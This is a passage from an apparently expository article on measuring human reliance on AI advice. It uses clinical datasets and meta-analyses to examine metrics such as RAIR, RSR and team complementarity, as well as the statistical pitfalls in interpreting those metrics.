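The function z converts a proportion to the corresponding number of standard deviations from the mean. For the knee radiologists, d′ is −0.99 − (−1.32), or 0.33. A value of 0 would mean that they could not distinguish the two kinds of disagreement. With a d′ of 1, someone with no preference for keeping or switching would choose correctly about 69% of the time.

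A second number, the criterion, measures reluctance to switch:

c = −½ [z(RAIR) + z(1 − RSR)]

A value of 0 means no preference, and the knee radiologists' value of 1.15 means a strong preference for keeping their first judgment. Their low RAIR therefore reflects both this preference and weak discrimination.

The reluctance to switch also lowers their combined score. With the same d′ and no preference for or against switching, RAIR and RSR would both be about 0.57, and their sum would be 1.13 instead of 1.07. The sum is therefore a good check for blind switching but an imperfect measure of ability, because it also depends on how willing people are to switch.

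The calculation of d′ assumes that the evidence for switching follows a normal curve with the same spread in both kinds of disagreement. Researchers cannot check this from a single RAIR and RSR, but confidence ratings can help by showing how hits and false alarms change as people become more certain. The knee study collected such ratings, but the eight counts do not include them.

### When a sum above 1 says little about the advice

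People can score above 1 without assessing the AI's advice at all. A radiologist might switch to the AI's answer whenever she feels unsure of her own. If she tends to be less sure when she is wrong, she will switch more often in cases where the AI is right. She may still be unable to recognise a bad recommendation.

Ma and colleagues classify each judgment by whether the person's confidence was high or low and whether the judgment was right. They count high confidence in a wrong answer and low confidence in a right one as mismatches. They point out that overconfident people may dismiss correct advice, while underconfident people may follow wrong advice. RAIR and RSR both depend on how well people's confidence matches their accuracy, so an improvement in either could come from people knowing themselves better, knowing the AI better, or both.

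Pooling different people's decisions can also produce a sum above 1. Suppose two radiologists switch at random, the less skilled one in half of her disagreements with the AI and the more skilled one in a tenth of hers. The less skilled radiologist was initially wrong in most of her disagreements, while the more skilled one was initially right in most of hers.

| Radiologist | Disagreements with AI right | Disagreements with AI wrong | RAIR | RSR | Sum |
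|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled | 80 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| More skilled | 20 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 100 | 100 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.24 |

Neither radiologist can tell good advice from bad, yet their combined score is well above that of the knee radiologists. The combined score reflects the fact that the radiologist who needed more help also accepted more of it, but it is not evidence that either judged the advice case by case. The knee counts combine 12 radiologists with different levels of specialisation, so some of the 0.07 by which their score exceeds the baseline could have the same cause.

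### Small and empty denominators

Calculating the rates for each person and then averaging them avoids this problem, but a participant's RSR may be based on very few cases. RSR uses only cases in which the AI was wrong and the person was initially right.

He and colleagues gave participants two batches of six questions, and the AI was wrong on two questions in each batch. A participant's RSR for a batch is therefore calculated from at most two decisions and can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. In the three groups they compared, RSR had standard deviations between 0.43 and 0.47, close to the maximum for a score between 0 and 1. Changing one answer could move a participant's score from 0 to 1.

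A participant whose first judgment was wrong on both questions with wrong advice has no score, because her RSR is 0/0. With a 50% chance of being right on each question, this would happen to a quarter of participants. Leaving them out removes people who found those questions hard, and entering 0 treats them as if they had given in to wrong advice, which they had no opportunity to do. Either choice can change the results, so researchers should report which one they made.

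Small denominators are especially troublesome when researchers use the same answers to group participants and to score them. He and colleagues compared participants who underestimated, correctly estimated or overestimated how many of the first six questions they had got right. The groups' average RAIR and RSR add up to 1.32, 0.99 and 0.54, respectively. If these averages are taken at face value, the overestimators would have done far better by switching at random.

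But a participant who got fewer of those six questions right through bad luck would have been more likely to count as an overestimator and would also have had lower reliance scores. So some of the difference between the groups comes from how the researchers formed them.

Results from the second batch of questions support this suspicion. Before that batch, some participants received a tutorial that showed them their mistakes. Among those who had underestimated themselves, the sum of average RAIR and RSR fell from 1.40 to 0.75. Among those who had overestimated themselves, it rose from 0.53 to 0.88. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made the underestimators feel superior to the AI. A simpler explanation is regression to the mean, since groups chosen for unusually high or low scores tend to score less extremely the next time. Across all participants, the tutorial had no significant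 effect on second-batch results.

Entering 0 for empty denominators could cause both groups to finish below 1, and so could wrong advice that happened to look more convincing than correct advice. Regression to the mean does not explain this result.

Giving people more cases with wrong advice makes the scores vary less by chance. Schemmer and colleagues showed each participant 16 hotel reviews, and the AI was wrong on eight of them. Participants judged about 55% of reviews correctly on their own, so a typical participant's RSR would still be based on only four or five decisions, assuming they did about as well on those eight reviews as on the others. Including so many errors also meant that the AI was right on only 50% of the reviews participants saw, compared with 86% in general.

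### Many decisions from few people

If the 507 initial disagreements in the knee data were all independent, the 95% confidence interval for RAIR + RSR would run from 1.01 to 1.13, just above the blind-switching baseline.

The decisions are not independent, however. They all come from 12 radiologists, some of whom may be much more willing to switch than others. Several radiologists also judged the same scans, so a hard scan could lead many of them to the same mistake. If this dependence made the standard error only about a fifth larger, the interval would include 1. The total of 1,548 decisions is also unexplained, and if it counts some decisions twice, the interval is too narrow for that reason as well. The knee counts are therefore only weak evidence that the radiologists could tell good advice from bad.

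A multilevel statistical model can address much of this by treating each decision as one observation while allowing people to differ in their willingness to switch and cases to differ in difficulty. Participants with few relevant cases then contribute little information, and researchers don't have to calculate 0/0 for participants with none. To test whether an explanation improves discrimination, researchers can check whether it increases advice-following more when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

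*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a test of this kind. In one comparison, the estimated difference was 0.14 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.17. This result is compatible with no difference in people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, a modest improvement, or a slight decline.

### Comparing studies with different AI accuracy

Most of these measures change with the AI's accuracy, even if people respond to its advice in the same way. Suppose two groups both have the knee radiologists' RAIR of 0.16 and RSR of 0.91. If the AI is right in 90% of the first group's disagreements with it, that group's accuracy after disagreement will be 24%. If the AI is right in only 10% of the second group's disagreements, that group's accuracy will be 83%. The second group would appear to have much better judgment, although the groups differ only in how often keeping their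 first judgment was the right choice.

RAIR and RSR avoid this arithmetical problem because each is calculated within one kind of disagreement. But people may respond differently to a more accurate AI, with good reason. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Supporting Bayesian Reasoning to Mitigate Over-Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* that improving an AI's accuracy may worsen over-reliance.

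For example, suppose a radiologist is right 76% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and it is more likely to be the one with the higher overall accuracy. If she knows only the averages and cannot judge the advice on a particular scan, she should always keep her own answer when the AI is 70% accurate and always switch when it is 80% accurate. Schemmer and colleagues accept the same rule for AI errors that nobody can detect.

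Replacing the 70% AI with the 80% one would then raise her narrow over-reliance from 0% to 100%, because she would give up every correct answer that the AI contradicted. Her accuracy would rise from 76% to 80%. RAIR + RSR would be 1 in both cases, which correctly shows that she cannot distinguish good advice from bad. A reader comparing over-reliance in two studies therefore needs to know the accuracy of the AI and of the unaided participants in each, and preferably all eight counts.

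## How reliance patterns determine the accuracy of the human-AI team

Two radiologists who follow an AI's advice equally often can differ greatly in accuracy, because one may follow mostly correct advice and the other mostly wrong advice. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (journal version 2025), Schoeffer and colleagues therefore distinguish the quantity of reliance (how often people follow advice) from its quality (how well they choose which advice to follow). For yes-or-no questions, the quantity alone limits how accurate the final decisions can be.

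Suppose that the AI is right in a share *a* of cases and that the radiologist's final decision matches its advice in a share *r*. Let *t* be the share of cases in which she follows correct advice. She then follows wrong advice in *r* − *t* of cases and overrides it in the remaining (1 − *a*) − (*r* − *t*). Her final decision is right when she follows correct advice or overrides wrong advice, so:

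Final accuracy = t + (1 − a) − (r − t) = 1 − a − r + 2t

Her accuracy is highest when *t* is as large as possible. Since *t* cannot exceed *a* or *r*, the maximum is 1 − |r − a|. Her accuracy is lowest when *t* is as small as possible, but if *a* and *r* add up to more than 1, she must follow at least some correct advice. The minimum works out at |r + a − 1|, which gives the full range:

|r + a − 1| ≤ final accuracy ≤ 1 − |r − a|

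If the AI's accuracy *a* and the reliance rate *r* are both two thirds, final accuracy can be anywhere from 33% to 100%. Out of 30 scans, the AI is right on 20 and the radiologist follows its advice on 20. If those are the same 20 scans, she gets all 30 right. If she instead follows all 10 wrong recommendations and only 10 of the 20 correct ones, she gets 10 right.

### The visual framework

Schoeffer and colleagues plot final accuracy on the vertical axis against how often people follow the AI on the horizontal axis. For any AI accuracy, the possible results form a tilted rectangle. If the AI is 70% accurate, someone who overrides everything is at the leftmost corner, with 30% accuracy, and someone who follows everything is at the rightmost corner, with 70%. Reaching the top corner, at 100% accuracy, requires following the AI exactly 70% of the time.

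A horizontal line across the rectangle at the AI's own accuracy separates people who improve on the AI's results from people who make them worse. A diagonal line between the leftmost and rightmost corners shows the expected accuracy of someone who follows the AI's advice at random.

The plot helps compare interventions that have the same effect on accuracy. In a hypothetical example from the article, people initially follow a 70% accurate AI at random in half of cases, and are right 50% of the time. One explanation makes them follow the AI in only 30% of cases, and the advice they follow is always correct. Another makes them follow it in 90% of cases, and the advice they override is always correct. Both explanations raise accuracy to 60%, although, given how often they follow the AI, people choose which advice to follow as well as possible with the first and as badly as possible with the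 second.

Final accuracy exceeds the AI's accuracy only if people override more wrong advice than correct advice. If the AI's accuracy is a, this is impossible when people follow it in fewer than 2a − 1 of cases, which is 40% for an AI that is 70% accurate and 80% for one that is 90% accurate. Any higher rate short of 100% can improve on the AI, since even a single override helps if it corrects a mistake. Schoeffer and colleagues call any improvement on the AI complementarity. This is a weaker standard than beating both the AI and the unaided person, whose accuracy the plot does not show.

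Small samples can make a team look better than it is. Someone who decides at random when to follow the AI's advice will never do better than the AI on average, but may do so by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that a person who follows a 60% accurate AI on 95 of 100 cases, chosen at random, has about a 31% chance of beating the AI, because she overrides it only five times and needs only three of those overrides to be correct.

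They summarise the quality of reliance with a score called Q, which is 0 at the minimum team accuracy for a given following rate and 1 at the maximum. The formula for Q includes the AI's accuracy, *a*, although they describe Q as independent of it and therefore suitable for comparing studies. For example, someone who follows advice at random, and at least as often as the AI is right, has an expected Q of 1 − *a*, which falls as the AI improves.

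The difference in AI accuracy affects the comparison of two earlier experiments. Participants in an experiment on interactive explanations scored 0.29 when they saw static explanations, while participants in an experiment on fairness scored 0.53 without explanations. Following the AI at random would have produced scores of about 0.33 in the first experiment and 0.43 in the second. The fairness participants did better than chance and the others slightly worse, but around 0.10 of the 0.24 gap between their scores comes from the difference in AI accuracy.

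Interpreting a high position in the rectangle as skill in judging advice has a more basic problem. The knee radiologists' final decisions matched the AI's advice 71% of the time. Because the AI was 80% accurate, the radiologists' accuracy could have been anywhere from 51% to 91%, and following the advice at random at the same rate would have given 63%. They achieved 77%, which seems to show that they were good at choosing which advice to follow.

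If the people reading the scans had ignored the AI, their decisions would still have matched its advice 67% of the time, and they would have been right 76% of the time. Following the advice at random 67% of the time would have made them right 60% of the time. Almost all of their apparent skill in judging advice came from their skill in reading scans. Separating the two skills requires knowing what each person decided before seeing the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues leave out this first judgment because many real decisions do not include one.

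### Team accuracy from RAIR and RSR

With a recorded first judgment, the rates RAIR and RSR can be turned into team accuracy. Suppose that people always keep an answer that the AI shares. Cases in which both were initially right then stay right, and cases in which both were wrong stay wrong. RAIR and RSR determine the rest:

Final accuracy = P(both right) + RAIR × P(only AI right) + RSR × P(only person right)

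In the knee data, the radiologist and the AI were both right in 61.9% of cases, only the AI was right in 18.3%, and only the radiologist in 14.4%. With a RAIR of 0.16 and an RSR of 0.91, the formula gives a team accuracy of 77.9%. The actual accuracy was 77.3%, because the radiologists occasionally changed an answer that the AI agreed with, usually from right to wrong.

Setting RAIR and RSR to 1 gives the accuracy the team would reach if it chose the correct answer whenever either the person or the AI had it. For the knee data, this maximum is 94.6%. In the other 5.4% of cases, both the person and the AI were wrong.

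The ceiling depends on how much the radiologist's and the AI's errors overlap. With these accuracies, the ceiling would be 80.2% if the radiologist misread every scan that the AI misread, and 100% if they never misread the same scan. Improving the AI on scans that the radiologist already reads correctly would not raise the ceiling.

The formula also explains how the same behaviour can help one team and harm another. In each of these invented teams, RAIR is 0.6 and RSR is 0.7:

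| Team | Both right | Only AI right | Only person right | Person alone | AI alone | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 15% | 15% | 75% | 75% | 79.5% |
| B | 60% | 5% | 25% | 85% | 65% | 80.5% |
| C | 60% | 25% | 5% | 65% | 85% | 78.5% |

Team A achieves complementarity. In team B, the advice makes the person 4.5 percentage points less accurate, because the person makes few errors for the AI to correct and many correct judgments for it to displace. The person in team C gains 13.5 points but would do even better by copying the AI.

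For complementarity, the ratio of cases in which only the person is right to cases in which only the AI is right must lie between two limits:

(1 − RAIR) / RSR < P(only person right) / P(only AI right) < RAIR / (1 − RSR)

Below the lower limit, the team does worse than the AI, and above the upper limit, it does worse than the person. There is a gap between the limits only if RAIR + RSR is greater than 1, the baseline for blind switching. Beating that baseline is therefore necessary for complementarity, but not sufficient.

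With their actual RAIR and RSR, the knee radiologists would have achieved complementarity if they had been right in 48% to 63% of their disagreements with the AI, but they were right in 44%. By this calculation, which leaves out the few times they changed an answer they shared with the AI, they missed complementarity by a fairly small margin, even though they were poor at telling good advice from bad.

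It also shows that people who usually keep their first answer are most likely to achieve complementarity when they are somewhat more accurate than the AI. Keeping their answer is then usually right, and the occasional good correction from the AI improves their accuracy further. When the AI is more accurate than they are, the same habit makes the team much less accurate than it could be.

### The exact conditions for complementarity

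The formula for team accuracy assumes that people never abandon a shared answer. Campagner and colleagues, whose paper supplied the knee MRI counts, give a condition that does not need this assumption. It follows from comparing the patterns in which each party is correct, where each code stands for the share of decisions that show that pattern.

The final decision is correct in 001, 011, 101 and 111, and the AI is correct in 010, 011, 110 and 111. Patterns 011 and 111 appear in both lists and cancel out. The team is therefore more accurate than the AI if 001 + 101 is greater than 010 + 110, which can be rearranged as:

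101 − 010 > 110 − 001

The person's first judgment is correct in 100, 101, 110 and 111. Cancelling the shared patterns in the same way gives the condition for the team to be more accurate than the person alone:

011 − 100 > 110 − 001

Complementarity requires both. The right-hand side is the net loss from abandoning shared answers, which Campagner and colleagues interpret as a penalty for algorithm aversion. If people correct more shared errors than they introduce by changing correct shared answers, the net loss is negative and complementarity is easier to achieve.

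Under the agreement rule, patterns 001 and 110 never occur, and the conditions reduce to two comparisons:

- **Human correction:** 101 is more common than 010. When people override the AI to keep their own answer, they are right more often than wrong.
- **Algorithmic correction:** 011 is more common than 100. When people switch to the AI's answer, the AI is right more often than wrong.

If the AI is more accurate than the person, human correction alone is enough under the agreement rule, because a team that beats the AI must also beat the person. If the person is more accurate, algorithmic correction alone is enough for the same reason.

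Campagner and colleagues also compare these conditions with appropriate reliance, which they define as accepting correct advice more often than not and rejecting wrong advice more often than not. Under the agreement rule, this means that RAIR and RSR are both above 0.5. All three invented teams meet this standard, but only team A achieves complementarity. A person can handle most disagreements of each kind correctly and still lose accuracy overall if one kind is much more common than the other.

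Human correction has been linked to metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to recognise when one's own judgment is likely to be right. A radiologist with this ability would override the AI mainly when she had good reason to. But human correction also depends on how often she and the AI are each right when they disagree, so it is not a pure measure of the ability.

### The seven clinical datasets

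Campagner and colleagues apply the conditions to seven datasets in which clinicians recorded a judgment before seeing AI advice. The three large endoscopy datasets in the middle of the table come from one study of 274 medical professionals across Europe, who assessed potential bleeding, inflammatory lesions of the small bowel, and the severity of ulcerative colitis on the UCEIS scale.

| Dataset | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
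|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 82 | 1 | 238 | 46 | 21 | 202 | 11 | 947 |
| ECG | 168 | 1 | 102 | 71 | 12 | 71 | 0 | 415 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 363 | 4 | 649 | 376 | 75 | 410 | 53 | 3,219 |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 460 | 3 | 350 | 184 | 61 | 336 | 10 | 3,076 |
| Endoscopy, UCEIS | 182 | 52 | 345 | 174 | 141 | 494 | 15 | 2,933 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 1,126 | 245 | 251 | 827 | 540 | 954 | 173 | 6,464 |
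| Spinal X-rays | 4 | 10 | 9 | 38 | 5 | 45 | 16 | 161 |

The next table gives the accuracies and the three differences needed to check for complementarity, all calculated from these counts.

| Dataset | Person alone | AI alone | Final decision | 101 − 010 | 011 − 100 | 110 − 001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | −36 | 25 | 10 |
| ECG | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | −31 | 59 | −1 |
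| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | −239 | 301 | 49 |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | −14 | 123 | 7 |
| Endoscopy, UCEIS | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 149 | 33 | −37 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 703 | 287 | −72 |
| Spinal X-rays | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 36 | 33 | 6 |

Complementarity occurred in the last three datasets. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians and human correction did not hold. Algorithmic correction held in all seven, so when clinicians switched their answers, they were right to do so more often than not, even in the datasets where the team did worse than the AI.

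The UCEIS result is perhaps the most surprising, because the team was more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI even though the clinicians rejected correct advice 345 times and accepted it only 174 times. They made up for this by keeping 494 correct judgments that the AI contradicted. A team can therefore achieve complementarity without meeting Campagner and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance.

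Handling disagreements explains less than half of the UCEIS team's improvement over the clinicians alone. Of the 70 extra correct decisions, a net 33 came from switches to the AI's answer and a net 37 from patterns 001 and 110. Because UCEIS is a scale, the clinician and the AI may have started with different answers in many of those 37. These 37 improve the team's accuracy, but RAIR and RSR do not capture them.

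The spinal X-ray team gained accuracy even though the orthopaedists lost a net six correct decisions by abandoning answers they shared with the AI. That loss was small compared with the 36 and 33 in the other two columns. The team's gain of about nine points is the largest, but it comes from the smallest study, and the study's total, like those for knee MRI and ECG, is unexplained.

The European endoscopy totals do not match a design in which every participant judged every case either. Each part had 30 cases, so 274 people would have made 8,220 decisions per part. The actual totals are 5,149 for bleeding, 4,480 for the small bowel and 4,336 for UCEIS, and none is a multiple of 30. Perhaps many people took part in only some of the tasks and some left cases unanswered, but Campagner and colleagues do not explain the totals.

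This is also a reason to treat small differences with caution. In the small-bowel data, human correction failed by 336 to 350, and the team was only half a percentage point less accurate than the AI. It is more reasonable to call this a near tie than a clear failure.

Campagner and colleagues describe the case studies as illustrations, not a controlled test. No dataset could refute the exact conditions, because they are a rearrangement of the definition of complementarity. Human correction failed in all four unsuccessful teams, but this is less informative than it looks. When the AI is more accurate and people rarely abandon answers they share with it, failing at human correction is almost the same as failing to beat the AI. The data can show how often complementarity occurs and which patterns account for it, but not why people behaved as they did.

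### Is there a dominance trap?

Campagner and colleagues interpret the four unsuccessful teams as evidence of a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less likely to intervene when it is wrong. They warn that growing overreliance on such a system leaves people fewer opportunities to correct it.

The counts only weakly support this explanation. In the four datasets without complementarity, the clinicians kept between 85% and 91% of the correct judgments that the AI contradicted. In the colorectal and UCEIS datasets, where the teams achieved complementarity, the clinicians kept only 64% and 78%. Among the groups that achieved complementarity, only the orthopaedists had a rate as high as 90%.

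The unsuccessful teams overrode the AI too often. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their wrong answers between 59% and 84% of the time. A 2023 radiology study by Agarwal and colleagues, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), similarly found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

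Comparing the bleeding and UCEIS datasets suggests a simpler explanation:

| | Bleeding | UCEIS |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| RSR | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Only AI right | 1,025 cases | 519 cases |
| Only person right | 485 cases | 635 cases |
| Complementarity | No | Yes |

The clinicians assessing bleeding were better at both accepting correct advice and resisting wrong advice, but only the UCEIS team achieved complementarity. If the UCEIS clinicians had accepted correct advice and resisted wrong advice at the bleeding group's rates, their final accuracy would have risen from 84.2% to 85.6%. With the UCEIS group's rates, the bleeding group's accuracy would have fallen from 77.9% to 76.6%.

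The difference was in the mix of disagreements. In the bleeding data, the AI was right in about two-thirds of them, so clinicians who usually kept their own answers were usually wrong to do so. A more accurate AI can make human correction fail in this way even if nobody's behaviour changes.

A dominance trap could still exist. Demonstrating one would require giving comparable people the same cases with AI systems of different accuracy, and finding that they resisted wrong advice less often when the AI was more accurate. The seven datasets cannot provide this comparison because they also differ in task, participants and type of AI.

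Campagner and colleagues argue that designers should aim for "functional de-correlation", meaning that people and AI systems should make different errors. This would raise the maximum accuracy a team could reach, but it does not explain which of the seven teams succeeded. In the colorectal data, the clinician and the AI were both wrong in 13% of cases, about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. If the team had resolved every disagreement correctly, its accuracy would have been 87.0%, well below the knee team's maximum of 94.6%. Yet the colorectal team achieved complementarity because its clinicians accepted 77% of the AI's corrections, compared with 16% for the knee radiologists.

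### How often teams achieve complementarity

Seven datasets are too few to show how common complementarity is. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a much broader meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies). According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, the meta-analysis covered 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, which are standardised measures of the difference between two conditions.

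The meta-analysis used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI performed better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. But they performed worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a g of −0.23, so leaving the task to the stronger of the two would have produced better results on average.

In the meta-analysis, teams tended to achieve complementarity when people outperformed the AI and to fall short of it when the AI outperformed people. The seven clinical datasets show the same pattern. People's reluctance to switch may explain both results, but the meta-analysis does not test this because it compares overall performance, not reliance patterns.

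In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) revisited the question for generative AI. They built a system in which AI agents search for papers, select those that qualify and extract the results. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 | 95% confidence interval, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
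| Team against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The broad conclusion still held after the technology changed, but the figures do not show that teams are getting worse. The 2026 analysis excludes the simple predictive models that were common in the earlier studies. It includes writing and other creative tasks, and it combines measures such as speed and quality with accuracy. These differences could explain a change in the average.

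Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come with a measurement of the AI working alone, so the evidence on complementarity is also limited. The experiments that included this measurement may differ from the rest. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular team. Using the better of the human's and the AI's measured performance as the benchmark may also set it slightly too high, because when the two are close, one sometimes scores higher by chance.

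The automated method is another reason for caution, because the AI agents may have missed studies or extracted the wrong numbers, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves. A second agent from a different model family largely agreed with the first, but both could have made the same mistakes.

Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results than other arrangements. This is consistent with the arithmetic of reliance patterns, since people can't pick the wrong one of two competing answers if they never have to choose between them. But the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the association as a hypothesis to test.

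The average may also be low because most experiments give people little chance to learn when the AI is right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study had a single session of about 30 trials, no practice, and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any condition with this feedback.

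The estimated g for complementarity was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither was clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger in studies that gave explanations, where g was 0.30 with feedback (95% interval −0.18 to 0.48) and −0.31 without it (−0.48 to −0.11).

An explanation may be of little use to someone who never finds out whether it led her to the right answer. Feedback could help her learn which kinds of case the AI gets wrong, which should raise both RAIR and RSR. However, the positive estimate for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 effect sizes, and none of the 74 papers reported an experiment that gave feedback to only some participants. Berger and colleagues therefore cannot rule out that the studies with feedback used tasks on which complementarity was easier to achieve.

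## Obtaining the first judgment and telling influence from coincidence

Saying that a radiologist relied on an AI means that its advice made a difference to her decision. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) defines an AI as having caused a decision if the person would have decided differently without it. A cancer that a clinician detects with AI assistance is a "counterfactual true positive" if she would have missed it alone. If she would have found it anyway, the AI did not cause the decision, even though its advice was right and she agreed with it.

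Once a radiologist has seen the AI's advice on a scan, nobody can observe what she would have decided without it. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) describes the choices she would make under each possible recommendation as "potential decisions". For a yes-or-no question there are three: her decision if the AI recommends yes, if it recommends no, and if it makes no recommendation. Some people would follow either recommendation, some would do the opposite, and others would give the same answer in all three situations.

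A recorded first judgment stands in for the decision a person would make without a recommendation, but her decision when the AI agrees or her decision when it disagrees always remains unknown. Suppose she sees a lesion, the AI agrees, and she keeps her answer. She might have kept it against any advice, or dropped it if the AI had disagreed. If the lesion is real, her first judgment, the AI's recommendation and her final answer are all correct, so the pattern is 111 in both cases.

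### What each procedure can observe

The most direct way to learn what people think without advice is to ask them before showing them any. Psychologists call this arrangement the judge-advisor system. Participants in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) followed this sequence to make yes-or-no predictions about people from their profiles. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) include the first prediction in their definition of reliance and use it to calculate how well someone could do by best combining her own information with the AI's.

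Researchers can instead show the advice from the start and compare the resulting decisions with those made without it. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a setting in which a judge receives an algorithm's recommendation in randomly selected cases. Researchers can then evaluate the judge alone, the judge with the recommendation, and the algorithm alone. The evaluation assumes that a recommendation in one case doesn't affect the judge's decisions in others, which may be false if she learns from the recommendations she sees.

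A third possibility is to show advice only under set conditions, such as when the person asks for it or when her first answer contradicts the AI's.

| Procedure | What researchers observe in each case | What they can only estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment, then advice | All eight patterns | Whether a change came from the advice or from a second look |
| Advice from the start, with an unassisted group | The last two digits | The first digit, and therefore how many people the advice helped or misled |
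| Advice on request | The last two digits, and whether the person asked | What she would have decided if she had made the other choice |
| Advice only after disagreement | Six patterns (001 and 110 cannot occur) | What people would have done after learning that the AI agreed and getting a second chance |

Even the full three-digit code does not prove that the advice caused a change of answer, since people sometimes correct themselves when they look again. The clinical counts allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. The knee radiologists changed about 1% of the answers that matched the AI's and 13% of those that differed, so second thoughts alone probably explain few of their switches. The orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays changed 14% and 44%. If they were equally prone to second thoughts whether or not the AI agreed, nearly a third of their switches to its answer would have happened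 anyway. The true share could be higher, because disagreements probably involve harder images. A control group that looks twice without advice would settle the question, but adding one is expensive when the participants are surgeons.

### A trial with hidden suggestions

A comparison group is essential when advice is visible from the start. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), for example, 13 family physicians in Spain each held 20 voice consultations with simulated patients, drawn from a pool of 40 difficult cases. Software randomly decided whether the physician would see an AI's diagnostic suggestions during a consultation. The AI generated suggestions even when the physician could not see them.

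The visible suggestions seem to have helped overall. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and after statistical adjustment the list included the right one in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the system, but the three physicians who judged the diagnoses did not know which consultations had been assisted.

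In 51 of the assisted consultations, the AI's main suggestion was wrong, and the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of them (57%). Most studies of over-reliance with visible advice would have only this figure. In the unassisted consultations, the AI's suggestion was hidden from the physician. It was wrong in 47 of them, and the physician's first diagnosis still matched it in 19 (40%). Physicians could not have relied on suggestions they never saw, so Cusacovich and colleagues call a match with a visible wrong suggestion "adoption" and a match with a hidden one "error concordance".

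If physicians in the assisted group would also have made the AI's error 40% of the time on their own, about 21 of their 29 matches were coincidences and the suggestions caused the other eight or so. This assumes that seeing the wrong diagnosis never dissuaded a physician who would otherwise have chosen it. If it sometimes did, the suggestions must have misled more than eight physicians to produce the same total.

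The trial is too small to establish whether even those eight are real. The adjusted odds of matching a wrong suggestion were 2.08 times as high when it was visible (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19), and the adjusted difference was 17 percentage points (−3 to 37). Wrong suggestions may have misled physicians in anywhere from almost none to more than a third of the cases where they appeared.

Physicians also matched correct suggestions more often when they could see them, in 73 of 89 consultations (82%) compared with 47 of 73 (64%). This increase of 18 points is almost the same as for wrong suggestions, but that does not necessarily mean physicians could not tell the two apart. Most would have matched a correct suggestion anyway, which left less room for an increase. Of the physicians who would not have matched without seeing the suggestion, about half did so when they saw a correct one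 and just over a quarter when they saw a wrong one.

Another comparison suggests that counting matches may understate the harm, because a wrong suggestion can lead a physician away from the right answer without leading her to the AI's. The physician's first diagnosis was correct in 79 assisted and 61 unassisted consultations. If we assume that, whenever the AI was right, the physician was correct if and only if she matched it, subtracting those matches leaves six correct diagnoses in the 51 consultations with a visible wrong suggestion (12%), against 14 in the 47 with a hidden one (30%). This comparison depends on only 20 diagnoses and is not adjusted for differences between physicians or cases.

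The 51 and 47 consultations with wrong suggestions may also differ in ways that randomisation cannot correct, because the AI based its suggestions on a conversation that the physician steered. If she pursued the wrong diagnosis, her questions would have given the AI evidence about that diagnosis and little about the right one, which may be why she and the AI so often made the same mistake. In the assisted consultations, the AI's prompts could in turn have changed her questions, and therefore its later suggestions.

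One of the trial's exploratory results may also reflect coincidence. Accuracy was 44 points higher with AI assistance in the hardest quarter of cases and 8 points lower in the easiest. The researchers classed a case as hard if unassisted physicians did badly on it, but each case had only about three unassisted consultations. A case that two or three physicians happened to miss would count as hard, and the assisted physicians would probably do better on it even if the AI had no effect. Cusacovich and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis.

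### When the procedure changes the classification

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested all the ways of presenting advice except the full sequence in which everyone answers before seeing it. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

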